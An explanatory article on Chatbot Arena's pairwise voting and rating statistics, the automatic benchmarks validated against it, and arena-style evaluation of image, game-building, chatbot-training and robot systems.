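# Wei-Lin Chiang's Chatbot Arena and the spread of arena-style evaluation across AI

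## How the Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people send a prompt to two unnamed AI models, read both answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into one rating for each AI model, and the site publishes the ratings as a ranked leaderboard. Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Ion Stoica and others, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built the site within LMSYS, a research collective. The site opened in April 2023. The first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models using 4,700 votes.

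The site has changed its name twice. In September 2024 the team moved it to its own website under the name LMArena, hoping for "more independence" (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, by which time it counted more than 5 million monthly users.

### Why votes, and why live prompts

The Arena grew out of the difficulty of evaluating Vicuna, an open chatbot that Chiang's group trained early in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Chiang recalled in a Latent Space podcast interview, *In the Arena*, that evaluation was the hardest part, because the group could not show that Vicuna was better than its rivals or how far it trailed GPT-4. The group added other models to its existing demonstration website, then added a side-by-side view, and then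 hid the models' names, so that visitors rather than the developers would decide which model was better. Vicuna came top of the first leaderboard, so it mattered that its developers had not judged it themselves.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem with most tests of language models, which use a fixed list of questions and an answer key. Such tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them, but the questions circulate and eventually appear in the text developers use to train new models, so a high score may reflect memory. Much of what people ask of a chatbot also has no right answer to put in a key. In the interview, Chiang gave the example of a request for help with an email.

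When a question has no answer key, a person has to judge the answers. Scoring each answer out of ten would require thousands of strangers to share one grading rubric, which Chiang and colleagues thought unrealistic. They asked voters only which of two answers is better, because a harsh voter and a lenient one can still agree on that.

Visitors also type whatever prompts they like, so there is no fixed list to leak. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, they found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest held only 1% of the total. But nobody can run the same test again. Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, raised this objection on an earlier episode of the same podcast, saying that the same person might vote differently on another day. Chiang conceded that live voting costs more than a fixed test and that developers still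 need fixed tests while building a model.

### One battle

A comparison of this kind is a battle, and it runs as follows.

1. The visitor types any prompt.
2. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names.
3. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects both answers as bad. Anyone who cannot decide yet may continue the conversation with both models first.
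4. The site reveals the names. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, it then draws new models for the next prompt.

Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. Because a model can disclose its identity during a conversation, the team at first discarded conversations that contained names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began using a language model to find prompts that try to uncover a model's identity, which accounted for less than 4% of votes. That month it also reduced the number of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. In September 2025 it added a filter for people whose votes look arbitrary.

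Arena made a larger change in May 2026, when it started to count votes from battles that begin partway through a chat with a single model. It had already been turning 10% of these chats into battles. When it began counting the votes, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both biases alongside the ratings and subtracts them, the same method it uses to adjust for an answer's style.

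### From votes to a score

The Arena score uses the scale of chess ratings, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. For models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When two models have equal ratings, the formula predicts that each wins 50% of the votes between them. If A beats B in 60% of votes, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, the gaps add up to about 141 points and the odds multiply to 2.25. The formula then predicts that A beats C in about 69% of votes, even if the two were never compared directly. A leaderboard of hundreds of models depends on such predictions, since no site could collect enough votes on every possible pair.

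Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave each prediction the same. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024), a blog post, reproduces the site's code, in which the constant added to every rating is 1,000 by convention, though zero would work as well.

The prediction about A and C also rests on a strong assumption, that each model is equally strong for every voter and every prompt. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of three ratings can represent those preferences. A model's strength can also vary with the prompt. In the 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge between GPT-4 and the open model Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. On the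 Arena's scale, the first result is a gap of nearly 600 points and the second a gap of about 20. Thirty prompts give only rough estimates, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. An overall score averages over such differences, so it depends on what visitors ask.

### Why the site gave up Elo

At first the team computed ratings with the Elo system, which chess federations use. After each battle, a model's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and E is the probability of a win predicted from the two models' current ratings. With K set to 10, if two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 5 points and the loser drops 5. LMSYS chose this method because it could rate a new model after relatively few battles and did not need votes on every pair of models.

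The ratings depend on the order of the votes because recent battles count for more. When the team processed the same votes in reverse order, the ratings shifted substantially. A smaller K makes the ratings more stable, but a strong new model then takes longer to rise. For some months, the team worked around the order problem by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results, which gave stable ratings but margins of error that were too wide.

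In December 2023 the team switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It keeps the earlier method's formula for the probability of a win, but finds the one set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes, taken together, most probable. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) gives two reasons for the change. Most language models stay the same after release, so recent votes don't need extra weight the way recent games do for chess players, who improve. The Arena also has the complete record of votes, so it doesn't need the game-by-game updates that a chess federation does.

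The Arena computes the ratings with a logistic regression. Each battle becomes a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others, and the regression finds the coefficients that best predict who won. Multiplying the coefficients by a constant and adding 1,000 puts them on the chess scale. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so a predicted "60%" means the share of wins plus half the share of ties. In the code that bryanyzhu reproduces, "both are bad" also counts as a tie, so a battle in which both models fail affects the ratings in the same way as one in which both do well.

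The new ratings were more stable than the old ones but very close to them, and the ranking was almost the same. Because the fit assumes that models do not change, the team had to separate versions that it had previously pooled. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June version 1152, which gives the older version a 57% chance of beating the newer one. LMSYS could not say why the scores differed. Visitors may have preferred the March version, but the gap could also reflect different voters and opponents. The site had retired the March version in June, so it was never compared with the newer models.

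The name "Elo" stayed in use after the Arena replaced the Elo method with Bradley-Terry. The results table in the December post was still headed "Arena Elo Rating". The following August, the team described the Bradley-Terry coefficients as what "we formerly called the Elo score" (full regression in LMSYS, 2024). In January 2026, LMArena still said in its *FAQ* that votes update scores through "the Elo rating system". The company has since corrected the *FAQ*, but most people still say "Arena Elo".

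### Weights, margins and ranks

Chiang and colleagues made the site favour pairs whose result was still uncertain. In a simulation, random pairing needed 54% more votes to estimate the win rates between pairs equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the scores equally well. A single strength per model does not describe every pair exactly, so even in the long run a model's score depends partly on how often it is drawn against each opponent. To correct for this, the 2024 paper weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. If the site draws one pair twice as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts half as much.

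Weighting cannot make up for missing votes. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that compared several rating systems and found Bradley-Terry accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. With uneven numbers, a new model could look stronger than it was. The most consistent system was Glicko, which e-sports leagues use. In July 2025, Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme and reported that it widened the margins of error. The wider margins seem to reflect the real uncertainty, which makes them the better guide to a new model's standing. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model also needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

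The team long used the bootstrap to estimate each rating's margin of error. They drew a new set of votes at random from the old set, allowing repeats, refit the ratings, and did this many times to see how far each score moved. Since July 2025 they have used a formula that gives nearly identical intervals with much less computation. Both methods account only for chance in which votes came in, so a bias shared by every voter would not widen the intervals.

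Ranks follow from the intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Arena now prints this range next to a plain rank by score. The company's released code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, comes with a worked example on votes published in July 2025:

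| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (tenth) | 1061 | 1055 to 1067 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first even on the least favorable reading of the ratings. The March preview could rank anywhere from second to sixth among the top ten. The leader's advantage is small, though. By the rating formula, it would win about 54% of votes against the second model and 59% against the tenth.

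### How good were the votes?

By January 2024 the Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with about 8,000 votes per model. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers. "We represent the people that come and vote," Angelopoulos said in the podcast interview.

To check whether those people voted sensibly, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students saw the answers without the models' names, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

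| | Against Llama-2-13b | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo wins, by voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo wins, by expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo wins, by expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality because voters agreed with experts nearly as often as experts agreed with each other. The figures are weaker support than they appear because both match-ups were lopsided. Two people who each pick GPT-4-Turbo more than 80% of the time will often agree even if neither reads the answers. Leaving ties aside, chance would produce about 75% agreement between the voters and the first expert on the Llama battles, and the measured figure was 72.8%. Agreement in the other three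 comparisons between voters and experts exceeded chance by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. None of the battles involved closely matched models, whose order on a leaderboard is most in doubt.

By win rate, voters and experts always agreed on which model was stronger, but the experts saw a bigger difference. The voters' 81.2% win rate against Llama-2-13b corresponds to a rating gap of about 250 points, while the experts' win rates correspond to gaps of between 330 and 370. The experts disagreed with each other in 10% to 20% of battles, which Chiang and colleagues attributed mostly to prompts with no single right answer. By the paper's count, voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of that difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Such voting mistakes pull every win rate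 towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between ratings.

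## Automatic tests that predict the Arena's ranking

Live votes are too slow and expensive for comparing the many intermediate versions of a model in training. By 2024 several research groups had built tests that a developer could run alone, for $5 to $20 per model, to estimate a model's Arena ranking. These tests replace the voter with an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers to a prompt or grades a single answer.

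An LLM judge can be wrong in consistent ways, so the groups needed human judgments to check it against, and they chose the Arena's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, called the Arena a "silver standard". They suspected that its voters reward surface features over accuracy, but it was the largest public source of human judgments. The usual check is to rank the same models by the automatic test and by the Arena, and then compute Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 when the two orders are identical and is near 0 when they are unrelated. With n models, and d for the difference between a model's places on the two lists, the formula is

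ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Some papers also report Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves and equals 1 when they lie on a rising straight line.

### AlpacaEval and its length correction

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. For each pair of answers, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

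The judge favoured long answers. AlpacaEval's developers knew this but left it uncorrected because the people in their data had similar biases. The bias became a problem once the test had a public leaderboard, because developers could raise a model's rank by making it wordier. Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by changing one line of GPT-4 Turbo's instructions. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

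Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fitted a logistic regression in which three terms add up to predict the judge's preference:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the tested model m and the baseline b, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- The length term is φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ its standard deviation). The tanh function flattens out, so once an answer is much longer than its rival, further length adds little.
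- The instruction term, (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others.

After the fit, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. The result still behaves like a win rate: the baseline scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 40% against B, B scores 60% against A.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same changes in instructions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that fell most were open ones fine-tuned on human preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

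The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could keep the answers that beat the baseline at a similar length and cut all the others to a few characters, and the regression would then attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, its win rate was 3.7% on the uncorrected test and 25.9% on the corrected one. A penalty on large length effects partly fixed the problem, lowering the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

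Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that the correction made AlpacaEval harder to game is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made AlpacaEval better at predicting the Arena's ranking.

### WildBench and its checklists

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) thought AlpacaEval's instructions were too easy. Those instructions include a question about the capital of Australia and more than 20 requests for recipes. For *WildBench*, the researchers took 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, leaving out tasks that three language models all rated as easy. Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions. For a request to write an essay on the G20 summit, the questions include whether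 the essay exceeds 1,200 words and whether it refers to ancient Indian history, as the user wanted.

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, goes through the checklist before comparing two answers. A model earns +1 if its answer is much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. Each model is compared with three baselines of different strength (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B), and its score is the average. To counter the bias towards longer answers, a slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the other.

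WildBench's best-known result is a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with Arena scores, but it is based on six models, the strongest of the 14 for which Lin and colleagues had all the figures. They had a fair reason to focus on the top models, since future models will compete there, but six is a very small sample. They also tried five values of K, the threshold in their length rule, and kept 500 because it matched human judgments best, so they partly fitted the test to the judgments it was meant to predict. That choice seems to have mattered little, since the correlation for the top six was 0.984 with or without the length rule.

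### Arena-Hard and the case against correlation alone

The Arena's own team built a third test, Arena-Hard, from the site's traffic. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from visitors. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. The team kept prompts with at least six of the seven, dropped topics with a low average score, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, for a total of 500.

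Two random samples of 500 Arena prompts gave rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.73 with the Arena's ranking of 20 models, while the filtered prompts gave 0.95 under the same conditions. The random samples did worse because they included prompts such as "hi", which most models answer equally well, so the judge's choice between them is nearly random. The Arena can average out this noise over thousands of votes per model, but 500 prompts are too few for that.

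For each prompt, the judge first writes its own answer, then uses a five-point scale to compare the tested model's answer with one from a baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It repeats this with the two answers' positions swapped. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the 1,000 judgments produces a score.

The choice of judge also mattered. The rank correlation with the Arena was 0.93 when GPT-4 Turbo judged, 0.77 when Claude 3 Opus did, and 0.97 when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged together. Lin and colleagues had found different judges nearly interchangeable on WildBench, so this sensitivity may depend on the test.

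Li and colleagues argued that correlation is not enough to validate a test because it ignores margins of error, so they proposed two more measures. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Confident agreement is the average score over model pairs, where a pair scores +1 if the test and the Arena both separate the two models and rank them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate them.

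| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confident agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

MT-Bench, an earlier set of 80 questions from the Arena's founders, shows why the extra measures are useful. Its rank correlation is close to the others', but it can tell apart fewer than a quarter of the pairs, so it is of little help to a developer choosing between two similar versions of a model. (Under the definition given in the paper, confident agreement could never exceed separability, and in two columns it does. The team probably averaged only over pairs that the Arena separates.)

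The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings, because it compares Arena-Hard with a different Arena ranking. The table above uses the ranking from all English votes. Li and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard with the Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, with and without an adjustment for the style of the answers.

| Arena ranking used as the target | Rank correlation | Confident agreement |
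|---|---|---|
| All English votes | 0.932 | 90.9% |
| Hard English prompts | 0.967 | 98.6% |
| Hard English prompts, only the Arena adjusted for style | 0.949 | 94.4% |
| Hard English prompts, both adjusted for style | 0.986 | 98.6% |

The abstract's figure is from the last row. It makes sense for a test made of hard prompts to predict rankings on hard prompts, but a developer who wants to predict a model's rank based on all English votes should expect 0.93.

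### Why one test has several correlations

All three papers reported that their own test matched the Arena best. Each also gave a different result for length-controlled AlpacaEval. The last column below, derived from the formula for rank correlation, gives the typical (root mean square) distance between a model's place on AlpacaEval and its place on the Arena.

| Source | Models | Target | Rank correlation | Typical error |
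|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | Arena | 0.98 | 2.2 places |
| Li, Chiang and colleagues | 20 | Arena, English | 0.919 | 2.3 places |
| Lin and colleagues | 14 | Arena, hard English prompts | 0.924 | 1.6 places |

AlpacaEval misplaced models by about two places in both of the longer lists. An error of that size lowers the correlation much more in a list of 20 models than in a list of 38, so the correlations of 0.98 for 38 models and 0.919 for 20 reflect similar accuracy in placing models.

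A test's correlation with the Arena's ranking also tends to be higher when the models vary widely in strength. The 14 models in the WildBench comparison run from Gemma-2B, with an Arena score of 980, to GPT-4 Turbo, with 1251. By the Arena's formula, GPT-4 Turbo would win about 83% of votes between the two, and almost any test will put them in the right order. Such pairs raise the correlation but don't show whether the test can rank closely matched models, which is what developers care about.

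When a test is compared with the Arena on only a few models, one or two of them can decide the result. On the 14 models in WildBench's comparison, the uncorrected AlpacaEval had a higher rank correlation with the Arena than the length-controlled version (0.960 against 0.924), the opposite of what Dubois and colleagues found. In the scores that Lin and colleagues published, two models account for nearly all of the difference. The Arena placed Llama-3-8B sixth and Qwen1.5-72B seventh, one point apart, but length control moved Llama-3-8B down to ninth and Qwen1.5-72B up to third. Without those two models, both versions of AlpacaEval would have a rank correlation of about 0.985.

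The choice of statistic can also change which test comes out ahead. On the same 14 models, Arena-Hard has a higher rank correlation than length-controlled AlpacaEval (0.965 to 0.924) but a lower Pearson correlation (0.925 to 0.951). A difference of a few hundredths is therefore a weak reason to prefer one test over another.

### When judges and voters share a bias

A test can correlate highly with the Arena across many models and still be wrong about a particular one. Lin and colleagues discuss a version of Llama-3-8B that researchers had fine-tuned with SimPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On AlpacaEval, even with length control, it scored 44.7%, compared with 34.4% for Llama-3-70B, a model almost nine times its size. On WildBench the larger model won, and the smaller one kept up only on creative tasks and requests for information. Lin and colleagues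 attributed the AlpacaEval result to its selection of tasks, only 9% of which are coding and mathematics, and to the way it prompts its judge.

Their table has no Arena score for the small model, so AlpacaEval's result could not be checked against Arena votes. Even agreement would have shown only that the judge predicts votes. If voters and the judge both favor long, well-formatted answers, that shared preference raises the correlation, and correcting only the judge for it can lower the correlation. Arena-Hard's results fit this account, since its ranking matched the Arena's most closely when the team adjusted both for style.

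There is direct evidence that people and language models share such tastes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (ICLR 2025) found no correlation between the preferences of LLM judges and more concrete measures of how well a model behaves. A test can therefore predict the Arena's ranking well and still be a poor guide to whether answers are correct.

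### The Arena adopts the correction

AlpacaEval in turn influenced the Arena. In August 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, cited AlpacaEval's length control and added a similar adjustment to the Arena's Bradley-Terry fit. The fit already had terms for the two models in each battle, and the paper added terms for the differences between their answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The fit estimates how much each feature sways voters, and the model scores then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

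Unlike AlpacaEval, they divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. An answer of 40 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is therefore treated as far longer than one of 20, while an answer of 520 is treated as about the same length as one of 500.

Length had the strongest influence on votes, and formatting came second with a much smaller effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

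The adjustment has a weakness that its developers acknowledged. It uses votes as they happened to come in, and length can go together with quality. A model that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers that may also be better, and the fit could then credit some of the improvement to length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang hoped to run randomised trials to separate the two. In April 2025 the team extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

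Style control had evidently become the default by August 2025. That month, according to its changelog, Arena made an exception for the leaderboard for web-search models and returned it to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, because style affected votes differently there. The 2024 papers' correlations with unadjusted scores therefore measure agreement with a ranking that most visitors no longer see.

The prompt categories have also changed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* says the company replaced the language model that labels prompts. The old labeller identified 49% of the prompts that a panel of four larger models labelled hard, and the new one identified 60%. The set of prompts behind the "hard prompts" ranking, which some tests track, therefore depends on the labeller.

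### New substitutes in 2026

Researchers still validate new tests in this way, now for systems that do more than chat. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic contest for deep research agents, which search the web and write reports. An examiner, Gemini 3 Pro, starts from a trending topic, follows links between web pages, and uses those pages to write a question and a checklist. The question requires both a chain of deductions and facts from several pages. Two agents answer, the examiner judges them, and it makes the next question harder or easier depending on the result. The contest ends when one agent wins clearly or builds a large enough lead, or when the contest reaches its limit on rounds.

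Gao and colleagues tested six agents with DR-Arena and reported a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Arena's search leaderboard. With six agents, that means the two orders differ only by a swap between fifth and sixth place. A random order would do at least as well once in 120 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the Arena's own order is less certain than the correlation suggests. Its second- to sixth-placed agents are only 17 points apart, so the second would win about 52% of votes against the sixth. Pearson's correlation, which takes the sizes of the gaps into account, was 0.74. The rival tests that DR-Arena outperformed had only four to six models in common with the leaderboard, and with four models a single swap between neighbours lowers the rank correlation to 0.8.

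To explain the one disagreement, Gao and colleagues suggest that voters may have overlooked invented numbers in Claude Opus 4.1's reports because they liked its writing. They may well be right, but they treat the votes as correct where they agree with the examiner and as mistaken where they don't. The correlation cannot show whether the voters or the examiner is right.

*K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for models that generate images and video. It starts from votes on K-Sort Arena, where people rank the outputs of four models at once, and keeps 500 items for images and 300 for video. To test a new model, it adds that model's output to the four in an item and has a judge model that can read images rank all five. The judge's ranking of the new output counts for more when its order for the original four is closer to the human one. The system also picks the most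 informative items first, so it usually needs fewer than 90 outputs from the new model to reach a result consistent with K-Sort Arena.

Part of that consistency comes from how they chose the items. They discarded votes that ranked the models too differently from the overall leaderboard, because they thought such votes were probably careless or untypical. Some may have been mistakes, but others may have come from prompts on which a generally weaker model produced the best picture, and removing those prompts makes the test more likely to agree with the leaderboard.

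## Arenas for images, video, science, software and robots

Many sites, including K-Sort Arena, have extended the Arena's blind vote beyond chat. On SciArena, researchers vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature. Visitors to 3D Arena have cast about 123,000 votes on computer-generated 3D objects. Other arenas rank models that make pictures, videos and games, or that control robots. On all of them, voters pick the better output without seeing the competitors' names, but most arenas had to change who votes, who writes the prompt or how votes become a score. Many of these changes are due to the time and work needed to produce an output. A chatbot answers in seconds, while a coding agent may need hours to build a game, and a person has to reset the scene each time a robot attempts a task.

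### Images and video

*GenAI Arena* (2024) describes a public site with separate rankings for making images from text, editing images and making videos from text. The site used the Elo method, which Chatbot Arena had already stopped using. A model's rating depended partly on whether it had played mostly "easy games" or "hard games". Elo should correct for this by giving few points for a win over a weak opponent, but the correction is only as accurate as the opponents' ratings.

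Experts reviewed 350 of the site's votes and judged 93% of them reasonable. The standard was lenient, since it included votes that were only "vaguely reasonable" and either choice is reasonable when two pictures are about equally good. The figure suggests that few voters were careless, but it doesn't show how often an expert would have picked the same picture.

*K-Sort Arena* (2024) describes a way to get more comparisons from each vote. The voter sees four outputs and either picks the best, which settles three pairs, or ranks them all, which settles six. This suits images better than long chatbot answers, because people can take in an image at a glance.

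K-Sort Arena scores each model by its estimated strength minus three times the standard deviation of that estimate. The model's strength is very probably higher than this score, and models with few votes are at a disadvantage. On the September 2025 leaderboard that Li and colleagues used, xAI's Aurora had the fourth-highest estimated strength (31.05) but came sixth, because its standard deviation was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the two models that overtook it. The estimated strengths of the models in third and eighth place differed by 0.87, which is less than one standard deviation of the difference, so their order is very uncertain.

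*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image generation, calls arena rankings the gold standard for comparing models overall, but adds that they cannot show which abilities explain a model's rank. A developer needs narrower tests for that, such as whether a model draws the right number of objects or spells words correctly.

Developers now present arena ranks as research results. ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) puts its image model first on Artificial Analysis, a site that lists price and speed alongside vote-based ratings. Seedream 3.0 scored 1158 and GPT-4o scored 1157, with margins of error of five or six points, so the two were effectively tied. Seedream's 47-point lead over third-placed Recraft V3 was well outside those margins and implied that it would win 57% of the votes between them.

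Alibaba built an arena called AI Arena and used it to evaluate its own image model, Qwen-Image. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) places the model third, 30 points behind Google's Imagen 4 Ultra. Alibaba left out prompts that asked for Chinese text because most of its closed-source rivals could not render Chinese characters reliably. This probably put Qwen-Image at a disadvantage, and the ranking does not measure Chinese text rendering, which matters to many users.

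### Games and chatbots built by AI agents

Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, wrote 108 specifications, each 2,500 to 5,100 words long, and had four coding agents build browser games from them. The agents built the games in advance because the median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the agent, which is too long for a visitor to type a prompt and wait. Visitors play two games made from the same specification and then vote.

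The researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model but report each agent's expected win rate instead of converting its strength to the chess scale. The expected win rate is the agent's average predicted chance of beating each of the other three agents. This is easier to read than a rating, but it still depends on which agents are included, so adding a weak agent would raise the win rate of every other agent.

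The votes showed differences that automatic tests had missed. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 tied on the researchers' tests of whether each game's code met its specification, but with players, GPT-6 Astra's expected win rate was more than twice Kimi K3's. The best and worst of the four agents were less than 15 points apart on the code tests and more than 40 points apart in preference. The agents that players preferred had tested their games by running them, rather than only checking the code.

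*RSI Arena*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), stays closer to the original Arena. Ten AI models each trained a chatbot from the same base model, without human help. People at a machine-learning conference and online then compared the ten chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own trained version of the base model. Visitors could write a question or draw one from a bank.

The researchers kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes, removing those cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers and others that looked unreliable. They also left out battles in which the chatbots could search the web, because answers with citations differ in style from ordinary chat. That left 795 votes for the ratings.

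The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. NVIDIA's chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 21 points before adjustment for style, but the two were level after an adjustment like the Arena's. Among the automatic tests, WildBench matched the human ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The chatbot with the best score on a mathematics competition ranked eighth of ten in the voting.

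In a second round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the style-adjusted gap to NVIDIA's chatbot. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind to 35, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The adjustment removes only the average effect of length, so a chatbot whose answers had been too short to be useful would still gain from lengthening them.

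### Robots

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers usually compare policies on a fixed set of tasks, with the same objects and lighting each time, but these scenes are hard to reproduce in another laboratory. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, dropped the fixed scenes and required only that the two policies in a comparison be tested under the same conditions. Evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies, all using the same type of robot arm.

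1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server draws them at random and gives only their network addresses.
2. The evaluator arranges some objects and writes an instruction, such as putting a roll of tape in a drawer.
3. The robot runs one policy. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible, and the robot runs the other.
4. The evaluator scores each run's progress from 0 to 100, says which policy was better and explains why.

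In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match the progress scores, often because the evaluator preferred one policy even though the scores were equal. In one case, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but one dropped it on the way and had to pick it up again.

The evaluators made 612 comparisons. A plain Bradley-Terry model would treat every task alike, so Atreya and colleagues assumed that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks:

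P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each group t, ν_t is its share of the comparisons and τ_t is its difficulty. θ_A is policy A's general strength, and ψ_A,t adjusts that strength up or down for group t. Each term of the sum is the chance that A succeeds at a task and B fails. The fit estimates these values from the preferences alone, without task descriptions.

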